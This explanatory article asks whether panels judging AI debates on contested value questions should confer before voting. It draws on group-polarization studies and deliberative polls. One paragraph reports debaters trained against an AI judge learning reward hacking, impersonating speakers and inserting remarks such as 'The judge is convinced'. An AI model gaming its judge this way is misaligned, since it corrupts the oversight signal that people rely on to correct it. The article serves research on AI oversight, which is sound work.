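# Should judges of AI debates on contested values confer before they vote?

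## Judges of AI debates and the choice between conferring and voting alone

AI debate is a method of overseeing AI systems in which two systems argue opposite sides of a question and a judge decides which made the better case. The judge is usually a person, and usually knows less about the question than the debaters do. When several people judge the same debate, the organisers have to choose whether the judges vote alone or talk to one another first. They could test both methods on factual questions by counting the right answers, but questions of values have no right answers to count, so the choice depends on how discussion affects people's opinions. Psychologists have found that some groups hold more extreme opinions after discussion, but political scientists who gave random samples of citizens balanced briefings and a moderator have reported more moderate and better-informed opinions.

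### How an AI debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI, proposed debate to address a limit on training AI by human approval. A person who could never steer a simulated robot through a backflip can still recognise a good one, and that is enough to train the robot. But the same person may well miss a flaw in a very long proof. In a debate, a second AI system looks for the flaw, the first one answers, and the person sees the whole exchange.

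In a debate, both agents see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the transcript and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so one agent's win is the other's loss.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where a user should go on holiday. One agent answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first agent objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge sees only the single line of argument that two strong opponents fought over, not a full list of considerations for and against each place. The hope is that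 either side would have used a better line if it had one.

All of this rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues present this as a hypothesis to test, and their own test was very small. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9 percent of the games.

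A verdict can serve as a decision, where someone who wants an answer accepts the winning agent's. It can also serve as a training signal, which was its original purpose. The two agents debate many times and adjust toward whatever wins, and the trained system can then answer questions without a debate. Human judges are expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict their verdicts and letting it judge most debates. Any quirk in the judges' verdicts would then spread to many debates they never read.

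Debaters in training also find the judge's quirks. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained models against an AI judge and watched for reward hacking, meaning tricks that earn reward without doing the task. When only one side spoke, that side began using impersonation and inserting remarks such as "The judge is convinced". Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, likewise treat debate mainly as a way to produce reward labels. Researchers are therefore already using debate for training, at least where somebody can check the answers.

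### Why value questions leave the judge unchecked

Experimenters have mostly tested debate on questions whose answers they already knew. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge debates over disputed claims about COVID-19 and scored the verdicts against the facts; the human judges got 70.1 percent right. Irving and Askell (2019) explain in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that debate is meant for problems with no other source of truth, since anyone who had such a source would train on it directly. But without one, experimenters can't measure whether a debate reached the correct answer. Irving and Askell therefore propose starting with questions where the experimenter knows the answer and the judge does not, and testing whether skill at judging carries over from one domain to another.

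Informed people disagree on contested value questions because they weigh values differently, so there is no agreed answer to check a verdict against. Take the proposal that an AI health assistant should keep a sixteen-year-old's questions about contraception private from her parents. Facts matter here, such as how many teenagers would stop asking if they expected their parents to find out. But two judges could agree on every such fact and still disagree about the proposal, because one puts more weight on the girl's privacy and the other on her parents' responsibility for her.

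More time to think may not end disagreement over values. Philosophers use the term reflective equilibrium for the position a person would reach once their judgments and principles fitted together. Irving and Askell describe it as the answer someone would give with unlimited knowledge and time and with their biases pointed out. Even then, they expect people and cultures to still disagree about which actions are good.

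This also weakens the claim about lying. On the contraception question, both debaters can argue without saying anything false. Carro, Mester and colleagues, who ran debates on subjective questions for *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), point out that the debaters lack a ground truth on such questions, just as the judge does. Researchers have raised this doubt since debate was first proposed. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether debate's central assumption holds outside domains where statements are easy to fact-check, and Irving and colleagues conceded that a reader could believe in debate for telling cats from dogs and still doubt it for complex moral questions. OpenAI's plain-language account, *AI safety via debate* (2018), listed value-laden questions among the things still to test.

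It may be hard to estimate how often judges go wrong on questions of contested values. A post from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, sketched a debate protocol that would tolerate human errors on a small fraction of questions. A reader asked how anyone could verify that fraction when many of the questions have no ground truth. One reply was that, in some cases, teams with more expertise and time would give more accurate answers. That works for a hard engineering question, but members of such a team might still disagree about the contraception proposal, even if they were better informed.

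### Why a panel, and what its vote means

If nothing outside the judge can be used to check the verdict, the choice of judge matters a lot. One person's ruling on the health assistant reflects how that person weighs privacy against parental responsibility, and an equally careful reader might rule the other way. The natural remedy is a panel of people who all judge the same debate. The organisers draw them at random so that they resemble the population the system will serve.

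A panel's majority can still be morally mistaken, but its vote estimates which side the population would take if everyone read the transcript. Five judges give a poor estimate, though a better one than a single judge gives. Suppose 60 percent of the population would side with privacy. A single randomly chosen judge would side with the minority 40 percent of the time. The majority of five judges who vote independently would do so about 32 percent of the time, and the majority of 101 judges about 2 percent.

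The founding papers contain little about such panels. Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges, but as a remedy for belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because one already likes its conclusion. Irving and Askell write mainly about aligning a system to one person's values, because they consider that hard enough already.

### Three ways to take the panel's vote

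Judges can vote alone. Each reads the debate and votes without knowing what the others think, and a rule such as majority combines the votes.

Judges can confer and then vote. Conferring here means that the panel members discuss the debate after the two AI systems have finished and before the vote that counts. The organisers get one set of votes and no record of what each judge thought beforehand, so if the discussion changed the judges' views, nobody can tell how much or in which direction.

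Judges can also vote, confer, and vote again. The first ballot records the view each judge formed independently, and the second shows whether it changed after hearing the others. The organisers then have to say which ballot counts, or what happens when the two differ. This takes more of the judges' time, and judges who have already recorded an answer may be slower to change it.

A discussion can end in a single group decision or in private votes. On a criminal jury that must agree, a member who still disagrees has to give way or block the result. When members vote privately, each can hear the discussion and still vote as they would have before it. The pressure toward conformity, where a member adopts the majority's view because it is the majority's, is therefore greater when the group must give a single answer, so evidence about juries that must agree is only a limited guide to panels that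 vote in private, and vice versa. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) separates these two arrangements in its experiments with panels judging AI debates.

### Four things discussion can do to a panel

Suppose five judges read the debate about the health assistant and rate the privacy proposal from 0 (reject) to 10 (adopt). A rating above 5 counts as a vote in favour. The table shows their ratings before they talk and after each of two possible discussions. Variance is the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean, so a lower variance means closer agreement.

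| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Judge D | Judge E | Mean | Variance | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 6.0 | 2.8 | 4–1 |
| After a discussion that polarizes | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7.2 | 0.56 | 5–0 |
| After a discussion that moderates | 4 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5.4 | 1.44 | 3–2 |

Group polarization means that the group's average moves further toward the side it already favoured, as when this panel goes from 6.0 to 7.2. In everyday use, polarization means two camps drifting apart, which is nearly the opposite of what happens in that row, where everybody ends up on the same side. Moderation means that the average moves toward the middle of the scale, here from 6.0 to 5.4.

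Homogenization means that members' views end up closer together, wherever the average lies. Both panels homogenized, with variance falling from 2.8 to 0.56 in the polarized panel and from 2.8 to 1.44 in the moderated one. A report that discussion "brought people together" could therefore describe either panel.

Domination means that the average moves toward the views of the group's socially advantaged members. The table cannot show this. Suppose Judge D, who gave the proposal an 8, is a senior doctor, and the other four judges have less schooling and less money. Then the rise to 7.2 is domination as well as polarization. If Judge E is the doctor instead, the fall to 5.4 is domination as well as moderation. Detecting domination therefore requires a record of who the judges are as well as how they voted.

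Neither discussion changes the verdict, although privacy would have lost 3–2 in the moderated panel if Judge B had also dropped from 6 to 4. The discussions still matter if the result is used to train an AI system, because the reward may depend on the judges' scores. Irving and colleagues consider letting the judge award a score between −1 and 1 instead of a bare win or loss. If the panel's mean is rescaled to that range, the side arguing for privacy earns 0.20 before discussion. The polarizing discussion more than doubles this reward to 0.44, and the moderating one cuts it by more than half, to 0.08.

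The margin also matters because Irving and Askell want a system that recognises when a question depends on disagreement between people, and then either picks an action reasonable on both views or returns the question to people for more deliberation. A 3–2 vote would prompt that caution, but a 5–0 vote would not, even though one of the five judges had rated the proposal a 3 before the others talked to her.

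### An open question, and the assumption behind it

The argument for voting alone is that judges then make separate mistakes, which tend to cancel out across a panel. One might skim a rebuttal, and another might dislike a debater's tone. If they confer, one judge's mistake can spread to the rest. The argument for conferring is that judges can share reasons that a vote count would leave out. For example, one judge may know how clinics handle confidentiality, and another may remember being sixteen in a frightening household.

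Irving and Askell's questions for social scientists include whether a majority vote is enough or whether having several people talk an answer through is stronger. They cite Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. Under the theorem, a majority of independent voters is right more often than its members if each member is right more than half the time, and less often if each is right less than half the time. They also mention the Delphi technique, a structured procedure for teams of forecasters, as a possible model.

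The question is still open. In its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, the UK AI Security Institute asks whether letting human raters discuss their preferences before they rate an AI system's output improves alignment, meaning that the system trained on those ratings behaves better. It adds that discussion can disproportionately affect a group's accuracy.

A verdict can be accurate only if there is a correct answer. The agenda's problem statement assumes that each output has a quality someone could in theory know, even if the raters cannot see it at the time, as when the consequences turn out to be unambiguously good or bad. Computer code fits this assumption well because it either runs or doesn't. The privacy proposal may not fit at all, because people could know every consequence of adopting it and still disagree about whether those consequences were good. An experiment might show that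 raters who confer get better at spotting broken code without settling whether conferring makes their verdict on the health assistant better or only different.

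## The case for voting alone: discussion pushes groups toward extremes

The case for voting alone rests on evidence that discussion tends to push people further in the direction they already lean. If discussion changed judges' views at random, organisers could use more panels and let the changes cancel out. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, wrote in *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999) that people who oppose the minimum wage are likely to oppose it more strongly after talking to one another, and that people who think global warming is serious are likely to insist on severe measures after discussing it together.

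Sunstein (2000), in *Deliberative Trouble?*, argued that a group with an initial lean tends to lean further the same way after discussion. He made the claim again in *Going to Extremes* (2009) and *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization* (2019), each time qualifying it with "usually" or "typically". He was arguing against an older and more hopeful view. Alexander Hamilton, one of the framers of the American constitution, thought that clashes of opinion made a legislature more careful, and the philosopher John Rawls thought that discussion pooled what people know. But suppose one panel leans toward the girl's privacy and another toward her parents, and each becomes surer of its view after discussion. Neither change is much evidence that the judges learned anything.

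In this research, "more extreme" means closer to either end of the experimenter's scale, so a judge who moves from 7 to 9 on the privacy proposal has become more extreme even if 9 is the sensible rating.

### From the risky shift to group polarization

The research began with a master's thesis at MIT, Stoner's *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk* (1961). Studies of this kind asked people to advise someone facing a risky choice, such as Mr. A, an engineer with a secure job and a modest salary who gets an offer from a new company that may fail. Participants chose the lowest chance of the company's success at which he should accept (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 in 10), or said he should refuse whatever the odds. A lower answer meant more willingness to take a risk.

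Stoner's participants were male graduate students of industrial management. They answered alone, and then each group had to agree unanimously on an answer. In Sunstein's account, twelve of the thirteen groups moved toward greater risk, accepting a lower chance of success than their median member had accepted beforehand. The students' private opinions moved the same way. This surprised psychologists, who expected from earlier work that a group would settle near the average of its members. Other researchers soon found this "risky shift" among groups of men and groups of women, and in some studies people were still giving riskier answers two to six weeks after the discussion.

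Discussion seemed to strengthen whatever lean people brought to the question. On some questions it reliably made groups more cautious, such as whether somebody should marry, or should board a plane despite severe abdominal pain. One early explanation, that members feel freer to gamble because the group shares the blame if things go badly, can't account for those shifts toward caution. In Stoner's own data, the largest shifts came on questions where most students already favoured risk, and there was little or no shift on questions where they started near the middle of the scale.

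In 1969 the social psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed that this effect was not limited to risk. They asked French secondary-school students for their opinions of President de Gaulle and of Americans, first alone, then in groups that had to agree on an answer, and then alone again. The students began with a good opinion of de Gaulle and a poor one of Americans, and discussion made both opinions more extreme. Moscovici and Zavalloni called the effect group polarization.

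An American experiment by David Myers and George Bishop is even clearer evidence, because it put the same question to groups that leaned in opposite directions. They asked white participants whether white racism was responsible for the conditions that African Americans faced in American cities. After talking among themselves, participants with more racial prejudice gave more negative answers, while those with less prejudice gave more positive ones. If these shifts had happened because one side had the better arguments, both sets of groups should have moved toward that side.

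Many of these experiments mix two effects that matter differently to a panel of judges. The first, which psychologists call a choice shift, is the difference between a group's joint decision and its members' earlier opinions. The second is the change in members' private opinions, which Stoner also found. Sunstein points out that requiring unanimity may itself make the joint decision more extreme, since the members with the most extreme views may also be the most confident and the least willing to give way. Private votes remove the effect of the unanimity rule, but they don't prevent discussion from changing private opinions.

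### How an uneven pool of arguments moves everyone

Conformity alone doesn't explain why discussion pushes groups toward extremes. If members only wanted to agree with one another, they would converge on the group's average, and that average would stay where it was.

The persuasive-arguments account attributes the group's shift to the content of the discussion. It holds that a person's rating reflects the arguments they can call to mind. Members of a group that leans toward privacy know, between them, more arguments for privacy than against it, but each member knows only some of them. When they talk, they hear new arguments from one another, and since most of these favour privacy, most members move toward privacy.

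The five judges in the health-assistant debate rated the privacy proposal 6, 6, 7, 8 and 3. Suppose each judge starts at 5, adds a point for every argument they know in favour, and subtracts a point for every argument they know against. Between them, the judges know six different arguments for privacy and two against. Some judges know the same arguments, so the columns below add up to more than six and two.

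| | Arguments for privacy known at the start | Arguments against known at the start | Rating before discussion | Rating once all eight arguments are known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Judge B | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Judge C | 3 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Judge D | 3 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Judge E | 0 | 2 | 3 | 9 |

If the judges share everything, each of them ends at 5 + 6 − 2 = 9, and the panel's mean rises from 6.0 to 9.0. Even Judge D, who already had the highest rating, goes up, because she hears three new arguments for privacy and only two against. Real discussions are less thorough, and people don't all give an argument the same weight, so a real panel is unlikely to move this far or agree this closely. Still, it can move in the same direction without any judge being vain, lazy or acting in bad faith.

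Selective sharing pushes groups further toward extremes. The psychologist Patricia Wallace, whom Sunstein quotes, describes members who grow reluctant to mention facts that might disturb an emerging consensus. If the judges voiced all six arguments for privacy and kept the two against to themselves, Judges A, B and C would each know six arguments for privacy and one against, and they would all rate the proposal 10.

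By the same arithmetic, discussion should have changed little if all five judges had known all eight arguments at the start, because they would have had nothing new to tell each other. Sunstein gives this as a reason why opinions on familiar, long-debated public questions are hard to shift. If the panel had instead known four arguments on each side, discussion would have moderated the judges' views, leaving everyone at 5.

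Suppose there are six good arguments on each side of the privacy question, and this panel knows only two of the six against. A judge who knew all twelve would rate the proposal 5. The panel's median rating was 6 before discussion, one point away, and is 9 after it, four points away. This is the main argument for voting alone. When the pool of arguments is skewed, Sunstein writes, the results of deliberation "may be far worse than the results of simply taking the median" of what members thought before they met.

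### Comparison with others, and the image of the group

The social-comparison account concerns how people want to appear to others and to themselves. Suppose Judge A thinks she takes teenagers' privacy more seriously than most people do, and she rates the proposal 6. Then she learns that the other judges gave it 6, 7, 8 and 3. The average is 6, so she is no more concerned about privacy than the average judge. She moves to 7 so that she can keep seeing herself as more concerned than most. Other judges who see themselves the same way also raise their ratings, and the average rises. They couldn't have made this adjustment earlier because they didn't know the average.

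If this account is right, people should shift when they merely see one another's positions, without any discussion. Allan Teger and Dean Pruitt found that exposure alone produced a substantial risky shift, about half as large as the one discussion produced. Sunstein warns against reading too much into this, because other people's ratings are also information. A judge who finds that several careful readers all rated a proposal higher than she did has some reason to reconsider, whatever they think of her. Either way, organisers who want two ballots should be careful about showing judges the first tally before discussion starts, because doing so may cause part of the shift they are trying to measure.

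During the 1970s psychologists argued over whether persuasive arguments alone could explain why discussion makes groups more extreme. Daniel Isenberg pooled the published tests in a 1986 meta-analysis and found substantial evidence that both arguments and people's concern about their standing in the group play a part. The two could work together or separately, though arguments tended to have larger effects. Concern about standing matters more on questions of judgment, in groups that value harmony, and when people answer in public. Arguments matter more on questions with demonstrable answers and when people answer in private. When a panel votes privately on a contested value question, the type of question favors concern about standing and the private vote favors arguments, so it's hard to say in advance which would dominate.

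In the 1980s, John Turner and colleagues developed a later account, self-categorization theory, which reintroduced conformity in a different form. People who see themselves as members of a group form a picture of its typical member and move toward that picture. The typical member need not be the average one, because on this theory a position is more typical the closer it is to other members' positions and the further it is from those of outsiders.

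A member's typicality can be scored as their average distance from the outsiders divided by their average distance from the rest of the group. Suppose four judges rate the privacy proposal 5, 6, 7 and 8, and think of themselves as a group opposed to some outsiders who all rate it 3. The judge at 7 is 4 points from the outsiders and on average 1.33 points from the other members, which gives a score of 3. The judges at 5, 6 and 8 score 1, 2.25 and 2.5. The most typical position is therefore 7, which is above the group's average of 6.5, so members who conform to that position will pull the average up. If the outsiders rate the proposal 10 instead, the most typical position is 6, and members who conform to it will pull the average down.

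The other two accounts give outsiders no such role. Michael Hogg, Turner and Graham Davidson tested this role in 1990 by confronting groups with outsiders who were either more cautious or more willing to take risks. Groups moved toward caution when they faced risk-takers and toward risk when they faced cautious outsiders. Groups that stood between the two kinds of outsiders settled on their own average.

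Sunstein thinks this account fits best where people can easily tell insiders from outsiders. Republicans, Democrats and lawyers have the kind of shared identity that strengthens polarization, while jurors and participants in experiments usually don't. A panel of strangers is more like a jury, but that might change if the organisers introduced its members as parents or doctors before asking them about a teenager's medical privacy.

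### Liberals and conservatives in Colorado

The experiment in Sunstein's case most relevant to a judge panel took place in Colorado in 2005. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together 63 citizens from Boulder, which is predominantly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is predominantly conservative. People talked only with others from their own city, so that the groups would be like-minded.

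All the groups discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The last two are mostly disputes about values, while global warming also involves disputes about facts.

Liberals became more liberal on all three questions, and conservatives became more conservative. Opinions within the groups also became more alike. In the working paper of the same title, Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie add that discussion significantly increased the division between the two cities. If the average rating rose from 6 to 7.2 in one city and fell from 4 to 2.8 in the other, for example, the gap between them would grow from 2 points to 4.4, even though people in both cities would feel that they agreed with their neighbours more than before.

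Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) report in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* that even anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme and more alike, which suggests that people changed their minds and not only what they were willing to say aloud. This later article seems to describe the same experiment, so it adds a detail rather than a second test.

The experiment is small. People who talk in the same group influence one another, so 63 participants supply far fewer than 63 independent observations. All three accounts also predict the result, so it doesn't show which is right. People from Boulder are likely to know the same arguments, to care what the others in their group think of them, and to see themselves as unlike people from Colorado Springs. The participants also differed from judges of an AI debate. The researchers had sorted them by city, and they supplied the arguments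 themselves, whereas judges read two opponents' arguments before they say anything. The result is good evidence that talk can polarize like-minded people on questions of value, but weaker evidence about a mixed panel that has just read a debate.

### What a panel of judges should expect

Random selection prevents organisers from deliberately choosing like-minded judges, but small panels often lean by chance. Suppose again that 60 percent of the population would side with privacy. About 42 percent of randomly drawn five-person panels would start with a 4–1 or 5–0 split, one way or the other, and the rest would start at 3–2.

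Sunstein expects discussion to polarize mixed groups as well as like-minded ones, as long as the members on the whole favour one side, though he expects larger shifts among the like-minded. Mock juries, for example, are mixed groups, and *Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000) found that discussion raised their high ratings of deserved punishment and lowered their low ones.

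Discussion strengthens a panel's initial lean just as readily when chance has made that lean unrepresentative of the public. In the 60 percent example, about 32 percent of five-person panels begin with a majority for the parents. If discussion polarizes those panels, they return the same unrepresentative verdict by a bigger margin and with more conviction. Anyone who reads the margin as a measure of public agreement will then trust these verdicts more, though they deserve less trust. Five judges who vote alone can also return an unrepresentative verdict, but discussion won't have widened the margin or made them more confident.

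A private second ballot gives only partial protection, mainly against conformity. In experiments in the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines alongside seven others who secretly worked for him. People normally made mistakes less than 1 percent of the time, but that rose to 36.8 percent when the others agreed on a wrong answer. One ally who answered correctly cut the errors by three quarters, and people make far fewer errors when they answer in private. So a judge who went along with the panel aloud may well return to her own opinion on a secret ballot. But secrecy won't help if five one-sided arguments have really changed her mind, as the anonymous answers in Colorado suggest.

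Panels that meet often may polarize more. A company that uses debates for training might keep the same judges for months. Sunstein expects a group that holds repeated discussions to keep shifting until its members hold views that none of them held at the start, though he admits that he knows of no study that tested this. The effect of meeting online, as many judges probably would, is also uncertain. Choon-Ling Sia and colleagues found in 2002 that groups polarized more when members could not see or identify one another than when they met face to face. In the same year, James Taylor and MacDonald found less polarization than they expected in two-week online discussions in a more realistic setting.

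Sunstein's argument is harder to apply to questions of value, because his sharpest criticism is of the idea that discussion is the best way to reach right answers. He notes that a society might have other reasons to deliberate. It might doubt that a right answer exists and still think discussion is the only fair way to make a decision that binds everyone, or it might value the mutual respect that discussion can create. Polarization, he says, does not obviously undermine all of these reasons. In the health assistant case, then, a critic has to object that discussion made the panel's verdict depend more on who happened to be in the room, not that it moved the panel from 6 to 7.2 when the truth was 6.

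A defender of conferring could reply that the whole population might also move to 7.2 if it could discuss the question. Sunstein considers a similar case, a discussion among all the citizens of a community or nation. The pool of arguments would be as large as the citizens' views allowed, and people who compared themselves with others would be comparing themselves with everyone. He doesn't think this would be ideal, since a thoroughly unjust society could deliberate at length and stay unjust. But at least no one's views would shift because some people were missing from the discussion. A five-person panel would hear only a small and possibly unrepresentative share of those arguments.

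Organisers would need more than one panel to learn how much of a panel's movement the whole population would share. They could give the same debate to panels that started with different leanings. If all the panels moved toward privacy after conferring, some argument for privacy would seem to persuade people wherever they start. If each panel moved further in the direction it already leaned, that would be group polarization, and the organisers would do better to use the votes that the judges cast alone.

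### What Sunstein concedes

Sunstein argues that when one-sided arguments and social pressure shift a group's opinion, the shift itself is no reason to trust the new opinion over the old one. He doesn't claim that polarized groups are wrong, and he thinks polarization probably strengthened the movement against slavery, whose position was then extreme. Nor does he think that people who shift are being irrational. It makes sense to move when the most numerous and convincing arguments point one way, and caring about one's reputation isn't irrational either.

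He also accepts that keeping like-minded people apart has a drawback. In mixed groups, high-status members tend to speak first and have more influence, while low-status members often stay quiet because they lack confidence or fear retaliation. People who are ignored in mixed groups may need to talk among themselves before they can state their case well. Organisers who mix a panel to prevent polarization may therefore let one member dominate. For example, a senior doctor may lead the discussion of confidentiality because the other four members hesitate to contradict him. Independent voting avoids both problems, but the doctor doesn't hear what the other four might have told him.

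Not every group polarizes. A lone dissenter with a very good argument can pull a group back, and groups with two equal and opposed camps often move toward the middle if their members are willing to listen. Sunstein lists other influences that organisers can partly control. People shift more when the others in the group seem friendly and similar to them, and when something reminds them of an identity they share. Members with extreme views tend to state them more confidently, which makes their arguments more persuasive. If members who dislike the group's direction can leave, those who remain will be more extreme still. A panel of strangers who focus on the task and all stay until the second ballot should therefore polarize less than a group of friends who can walk out.

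Sunstein's largest concession is that participants in deliberative polls don't polarize in any systematic way, even though they spend much of their time in discussion. He attributes this to how the polls are organised. The groups are highly diverse, a moderator runs the discussion, participants receive detailed written arguments for both sides, and nobody asks the group for a joint decision. He concludes that small changes in these arrangements might increase, reduce or possibly eliminate polarization. A panel that has read an AI debate already has arguments from both sides, and if its members vote privately, they don't need a joint decision. To match the polls, the panel's organisers would only have to add a moderator and choose a diverse group of judges.

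## The case for conferring: deliberative polls and informed changes of mind

An ordinary opinion poll records what people think when asked, even if they have never considered the question before. In the 1980s the American political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, which measures what people think after they have had good information and listened to others who disagree. Fishkin, Robert Luskin and their colleagues argue that these considered opinions are the better guide to what the public wants. *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, an essay from the non-profit Cosmos Institute, counts more than 150 deliberative polls in 50 countries.

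The argument starts from two reasons everyday opinions are often poorly informed. One voter among millions has little reason to study a question, because her vote almost certainly won't decide it. The economist Anthony Downs called this "rational ignorance". People also tend to talk politics with others who share their views, so they seldom hear the best case against their own. In a deliberative poll, each person is one of about a dozen in a room, and some of the others disagree with her.

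A judge of an AI debate already has a reason to pay attention, since she casts one of five votes whether or not she confers. She has also read both sides, but only as argued by two AI systems, which have no experience of being a teenager or raising one. By Fishkin's reasoning, if the judges would rate the health assistant's privacy rule differently after hearing from one another, their later ratings deserve more weight than their first ones.

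### The steps of a deliberative poll

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) explain the procedure and the reasons for it in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* The organisers first divide the population into groups, by age or region for example, and draw people at random from each (a stratified random sample). They do this because an open meeting would attract those with the strongest feelings. A sample of several hundred lets them check how well it matches the population and measure changes of opinion with some precision.

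Everyone in the sample then answers a survey before seeing any material or discussing anything, which gives the organisers a baseline for measuring change.

Participants then receive a written briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee whose members hold opposing views checks it for accuracy and balance. The briefing is meant to correct the uneven pool of arguments that Sunstein blames for polarization. In the earlier example, a good briefing would supply the four arguments against the privacy proposal that the panel didn't know, and the judges would end at 5 instead of 9.

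The organisers assign people to small groups at random, so that friends and political allies don't sit together. Larger groups are less likely to start out unanimous. If 60 percent of the population favours privacy, everyone will start on the same side in about 9 percent of randomly drawn groups of five, but in only roughly one in 760 groups of thirteen. Trained moderators take each group through the arguments in the briefing, ask for others, and give no hint of their own opinions. This way, the group hears awkward arguments even if no member wants to raise them.

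Each group also agrees on questions to put to a panel of experts. The experts can correct the group's factual mistakes, and because they disagree with one another, no single expert's authority settles the matter. Choosing the questions gives political opponents a shared task that doesn't require them to reach the same conclusion.

At the end, participants answer the first survey again in private. A control group answers the same questions at about the same times but gets no briefing and joins no discussion. If a news event changes people's minds in the meantime, the control group's answers should shift too, so the organisers won't mistake the effect of the news for that of the deliberation.

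### Why the groups need not agree

Participants in a deliberative poll answer the final survey individually, whereas other methods of public consultation ask for a group decision. In citizens' juries, up to about two dozen people try to agree on recommendations, and citizens' assemblies meet over several weekends to reach a joint answer. Moderators of a deliberative poll never call for a show of hands, and participants can argue either side without saying how they will answer the survey. The organisers can therefore study each person's opinion "free of social pressure to go along with the crowd", in Fishkin and colleagues' words.

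Stoner's groups, by contrast, had to agree unanimously. Answering privately should also weaken the wish to keep up with the rest of the group, which a balanced briefing alone would not do.

Even without the causes of polarization, balanced arguments might leave everyone where they started. Fishkin and colleagues expect opponents to move closer together because they think most partisans have never seriously considered the other side's case. When partisans do consider it, the arguments that are new to them come mainly from that side, so they should move toward it.

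People can also resist arguments they dislike. The psychologist Ziva Kunda distinguished reasoning toward a conclusion one already wants from reasoning that aims to be accurate. She concluded that people try harder to be accurate when they expect to justify their judgments or think those judgments will affect someone's life. A deliberative poll asks people to give their reasons to others who disagree, which should encourage them to aim for accuracy. A judge who votes alone online may never have to explain her vote.

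### America in One Room

The best-known American test took place in Dallas over a long weekend in September 2019, shortly before the presidential primaries. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited 526 registered voters from across the country, of whom 523 finished. Another 844 people formed a control group. The participants discussed immigration, the economy and taxes, health care, the environment, and foreign policy. They stayed in the same groups of about thirteen all weekend, alternating between group discussions and sessions with experts, each ninety minutes long.

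Participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Fishkin and colleagues concentrated on the 26 that divided the parties most. A proposal qualified if at least 15 percent of Democrats had rated it at one end of the scale and at least 15 percent of Republicans had rated it at the other. In each party, the majority of those who took a position also had to be on the same side as the members who gave the extreme rating.

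The table gives average ratings before and after the weekend for nine of the 26. The gap is the distance between the parties' averages.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Continue DACA, which protects people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.87 → 1.84 | 7.52 → 5.72 | 5.65 → 3.88 |
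| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Commit to a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.94 | 3.5 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |
| Expand oil and gas production | 3.9 → 3.21 | 7.0 → 6.47 | 3.07 → 3.26 |
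| Tax capital gains like wages | 6.35 → 6.49 | 4.61 → 4.58 | 1.74 → 1.91 |

Some of these changes were very large for a single weekend, while the control group's views hardly changed. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the US fell from 79 to 40 percent. Democratic support for the newborn bonds, a proposal from one of the party's presidential candidates, fell from 62 to 21 percent. Democrats had become worried about the cost of several such programmes, and about setting one minimum wage for places with very different economies.

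Fishkin and colleagues report that the parties moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals, though the published averages suggest 23. They count 19 of these shifts as statistically significant. One of the 19 is on the Trans-Pacific Partnership, where the gap didn't shrink significantly but Republicans crossed over to the Democrats' side. The number of significant shifts is 20 when measured against the control group.

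Participants who began at 0 or 10 moved toward their opponents on all 26 proposals, and on every proposal they moved significantly more than people at the extremes in the control group. The comparison with the control group is needed because someone at the end of a scale can move in only one direction, and some people would give a less extreme answer the second time anyway.

### Where opinions did not converge

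The exceptions are the last three rows of the table, where the gap between the parties widened slightly on the Green New Deal, oil and gas, and capital gains, but none of these increases was statistically significant. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that had divided them less sharply at the start. Fishkin and colleagues had predicted convergence only where partisans began far apart.

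Two parties can converge without both becoming more moderate. The parties' averages moved in the same direction on nearly three quarters of the 26 proposals, counting even tiny movements. For instance, Republicans became much less keen to cut refugee numbers, while Democrats, who already opposed the cuts, opposed them more strongly. The gap shrank because Republicans moved further.

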